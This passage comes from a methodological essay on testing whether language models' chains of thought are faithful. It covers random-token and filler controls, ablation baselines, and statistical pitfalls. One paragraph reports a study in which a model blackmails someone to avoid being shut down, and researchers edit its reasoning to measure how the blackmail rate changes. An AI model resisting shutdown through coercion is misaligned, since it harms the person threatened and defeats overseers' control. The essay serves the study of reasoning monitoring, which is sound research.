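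The rescaled score is unreliable when the chain adds little. On ARC Easy, the chains in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues added less than one point, so a one-point change in any accuracy figure would greatly change the rescaled score. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%. An altered chain that reached 68.5% would get a rescaled score of 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that it kept half of a benefit. Rescaled scores can also be negative. With the no-chain floor, OLMo scored −15% on CodeElo when the chain's words were shuffled.

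It is better to average the accuracies before dividing than to calculate a ratio for each question, because the denominator is zero on the many questions that the model gets right both with and without its chain.

Even a sound ratio can be very uncertain. The 55% has a standard error of about 19 percentage points if the three accuracies behind it are treated as independent, each from 198 questions. Comparing the conditions question by question would probably reduce the standard error, but readers can't see how uncertain the estimate is if a report gives only "55% retained".

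### Unfamiliar text is itself a disturbance

OLMo scored 13.6 points lower on GPQA with random words than with no chain. This gap is about three standard errors, so the random words themselves must have lowered the score.

Researchers had encountered this problem in feature attribution, which estimates how much each pixel or word contributed to a model's prediction. A common way to check these estimates is to remove the highest-scoring pixels or words and measure how far accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but when they trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels contained enough information for most of the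 original accuracy, but the original classifier couldn't use that information because it hadn't been trained on such images.

They also built a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a model trained on all 16. A retrained model lost no accuracy until they began to remove the four features with the signal. Without retraining, a fall in accuracy can therefore make useless features look important.

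*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier that correctly detected a tumor in an image but changed its prediction to "healthy" when the experimenters masked irrelevant parts and left the tumor visible.

The same thing happens with text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same words from the input of text classifiers in five ways, and accuracy differed by up to 10 points between methods. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with a mask token or prevented the model from attending to them. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, although deletion may seem the most neutral choice.

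Contrary to the usual description of the problem, Hase and colleagues argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a single trained model, since the experimenter replaced the words and the prediction changed. They object instead that the model never learned how to treat such input, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights. People expect the score to reflect what the model learned about the words.

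The same distinction applies to chains of thought. If replacing a chain with random tokens changes the answer, the answer depends on the chain. But the experimenter usually wants to claim that it depends on the reasoning in the chain, and the answer may have changed only because the gibberish disrupted the model.

Zaman and Srivastava suspect a similar effect in early answering, because cutting a chain can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence. They think this may explain why the test separated true from false explanations fairly well for Qwen on the fact-checking task but did worse than chance for Gemma. The two models may have reacted differently to the broken text.

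One remedy is to train the model on altered text. When Hase and colleagues added examples with missing words to the training data, accuracy on such text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method made almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average. But applying this remedy to chains of thought changes the model under study. A model trained with random tokens in place of its reasoning may learn to answer without reasoning, as the maze models learned to do with swapped records. The results would then apply to the new model rather than the original.

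### Lessons from replacing parts of a model

Researchers who study the internals of language models face a similar choice when they disable, or ablate, one component. They can replace its output with zero (zero ablation), its average output over many inputs (mean ablation), or its output on some other input (resample ablation). They can also add random noise.

Controls for chains of thought loosely correspond to types of ablation. A fixed string of dots resembles zero ablation, random tokens resemble noise, random words from a pool of chains resemble mean ablation, and irrelevant reasoning resembles resample ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Dots are also arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect them to be neutral either.

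Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure, and that small changes in procedure could greatly alter a circuit's score. They also point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the inputs an experimenter draws from, and preserve the rest. Random words drawn from thirty solutions to math problems likewise keep the vocabulary of mathematics, so comparing them with an intact chain can't show whether that vocabulary helps.

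Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can lower performance. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts something that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of its context. To measure how important a component was, an experimenter needs to measure the effect of deletion alone.

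They search for the constant that raises the model's loss least. If two replacements contain equally little information about the input but one gives a higher loss, the extra loss must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11% of that under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resample ablation. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the importance that the standard methods had measured.

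For chains of thought, this suggests trying several texts that are independent of the problem, as well as no text, and using the highest score as the floor. For OLMo on GPQA, the floor is 35.9%, the score with the chain removed, since random tokens score only 28.3%. For DeepSeek on CodeElo, the floor is 17.9%, the score with random tokens, since removing the chain gives a score of zero, probably because of a formatting failure.

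Using the highest-scoring filler as the baseline has two limits. Some models can compute at filler positions, so this baseline may be too high for testing whether a model needed intermediate computation. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favors scores that are high by chance, so the experimenter should choose the filler on one set of questions and measure the baseline on another.

### When unfamiliar text does too little

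A model may ignore unusual text, which can also make a chain look less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that they wrote by hand, or took from another model or context, had small effects on the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated when continuing from that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

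About a quarter of the foreign sentences had no effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own. Macar and colleagues say many of the foreign sentences were out of place, so the model ignored them or soon overrode them.

Deleting a sentence has a related weakness if the model goes on reasoning, since it may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the model's decision. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

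A reasoning chain rewritten in fluent English may still begin in a way the model would not have. Wang and Reid checked 335 long rewrites of reasoning chains with a procedure that accepts or rejects each token of a proposed text according to its probability under the model. The procedure rejected every rewrite at the first token, even when the same model had written the rewrite in response to a different prompt. Rejection at the first token doesn't show how unlikely the rest of the text is.

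### What a low score after random tokens can mean

A low score after random tokens has several possible causes, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model needed information from the chain | Removing the chain lowers the score about as much |
| The random text interfered with its use of the question | The score is clearly lower than with no chain |
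| The reply had the wrong format | Many replies contain nothing the grader can read |
| A special token ended the reasoning or the turn early | The score rises when the experimenter excludes special tokens |
| The model had been copying a stated answer | Masking only the answer lowers the score too |

On AIME, OLMo and DeepSeek scored zero both with random tokens and with no chain, so interference from the random tokens can't have lowered their scores. These results support the claim that the models needed something from the chain, but not that they needed its steps. On GPQA, OLMo scored 7.6 points lower with random tokens than with no chain. The standard error of that difference is nearly five points, so the drop could be due to interference or chance.

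A more direct check would be to put the same random tokens before an intact chain. If accuracy falls even though the full chain is still in the context, the tokens are themselves lowering it.

### Comparing question by question

Shuffling the words lowered OLMo's score on GPQA from 115 correct answers to 95. Whether chance could explain this drop depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong, which can't be determined from the totals. If shuffling made no real difference, losses and gains should be about equally common. A split at least as uneven as 30 correct answers lost and 10 gained would then occur about twice in 1,000 tries. With 70 lost and 50 gained, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about eight times in 100.

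McNemar's test, which Zaman and Srivastava used to compare faithfulness metrics, requires the result for every question under both conditions, so authors should publish these results and not only the averages. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons of this kind because hard questions tend to be hard in both conditions. Subtracting one result from the other on each question removes that shared variation.

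### Three hundred chains from thirty problems

For AIME, Chen and colleagues give a standard error of at most 2.9 points. This treats their 300 chains as independent observations, although there were ten chains for each of 30 problems and a model's results on the same problem tend to agree.

With m chains per problem and a correlation of ρ between results on the same problem, the standard error grows by a factor of

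√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For ten chains and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √5.5, or about 2.3, which raises the standard error from 2.9 to 6.8 points. A 95% interval then extends about 13 points in each direction instead of six. The correlation is an assumption, but large corrections occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

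Collecting more chains for the same problems barely reduces the standard error. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of chains for the 30 problems would leave it at 6.5 points, while spreading 300 chains over 60 problems would reduce it to 5.0. These standard errors apply to claims about problems of this kind, and a smaller one applies to claims about only these 30 problems.

To compare two controls on AIME, an experimenter can average the ten results for each problem under each control, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the error from the 30 differences. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for such paired and clustered comparisons.

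### Repeating the random draw

The result of a random-token control depends partly on which tokens are drawn. If an experimenter uses one random sequence for every question, an unusually harmful sequence lowers all the scores, and the standard error across questions won't reflect this. Drawing new tokens for each question avoids the problem, and repeating the whole control with several draws shows how much the result varies.

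Sampling several answers per question also makes small effects easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing results by question and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. One of Miller's examples has 198 questions, the same number as GPQA-Diamond. Under Miller's assumptions about question difficulty, one answer per question in each condition gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points. Ten answers per question give the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points.

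On multiple-choice questions in answer-only mode, an experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can also use the probability of the correct option as the score. This removes the randomness of sampling the final answer, but not of sampling the chain.

A good check on the whole procedure is to compare two conditions that can't truly differ, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from the same model. For a random-token baseline, these could be two independent sets of draws. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, its standard errors are too small. The paper cites a 2026 result by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

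### No significant difference is not equality

Many conclusions about controls are claims that two scores are the same, for instance that filler adds nothing. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this. Suppose filler scores two points higher than no chain, with a standard error of five points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 12, which is too wide to show that filler adds nothing.

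To show that two controls are equivalent, an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, say three points either way. The controls count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside those limits. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With three-point limits, this takes about 600 questions, even if the observed difference is exactly zero and only one answer in five is right under one control and wrong under the other. AIME's 30 problems and GPQA's 198 questions are too few.

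Testing many fillers raises the risk of a false positive. If none of 17 fillers has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a baseline only if the authors give these details:

- **Answering mode.** Whether the model could write freely, the exact phrase it had to complete if not, and how many replies the grader couldn't read.
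- **Length.** The number of tokens in the chain and in its replacement, and whether the length varied with the problem.
- **Distribution.** Where the random tokens or words came from, whether they could include special tokens, how many draws there were, and how often the correct answer appeared among them.
- **Examples in the prompt.** How many there were, and whether they contained reasoning, filler or only answers. For Qwen3-235B, adding examples turned some harmful fillers into helpful ones.
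- **Guessing rate.** The score for random choice and for always giving the most common answer, with the options shuffled.

A model may have done intermediate reasoning even when filler tokens score as well as the intact chain. On 3SUM, the two tied because the small transformers could do the necessary work at the filler dots. On easy questions, they may tie because the model needs neither.

Even if the experimenter rules out copying and harm from the random tokens, a large gap between results with the intact chain and with random tokens shows only that the answer depends on the chain, not that the chain is faithful.
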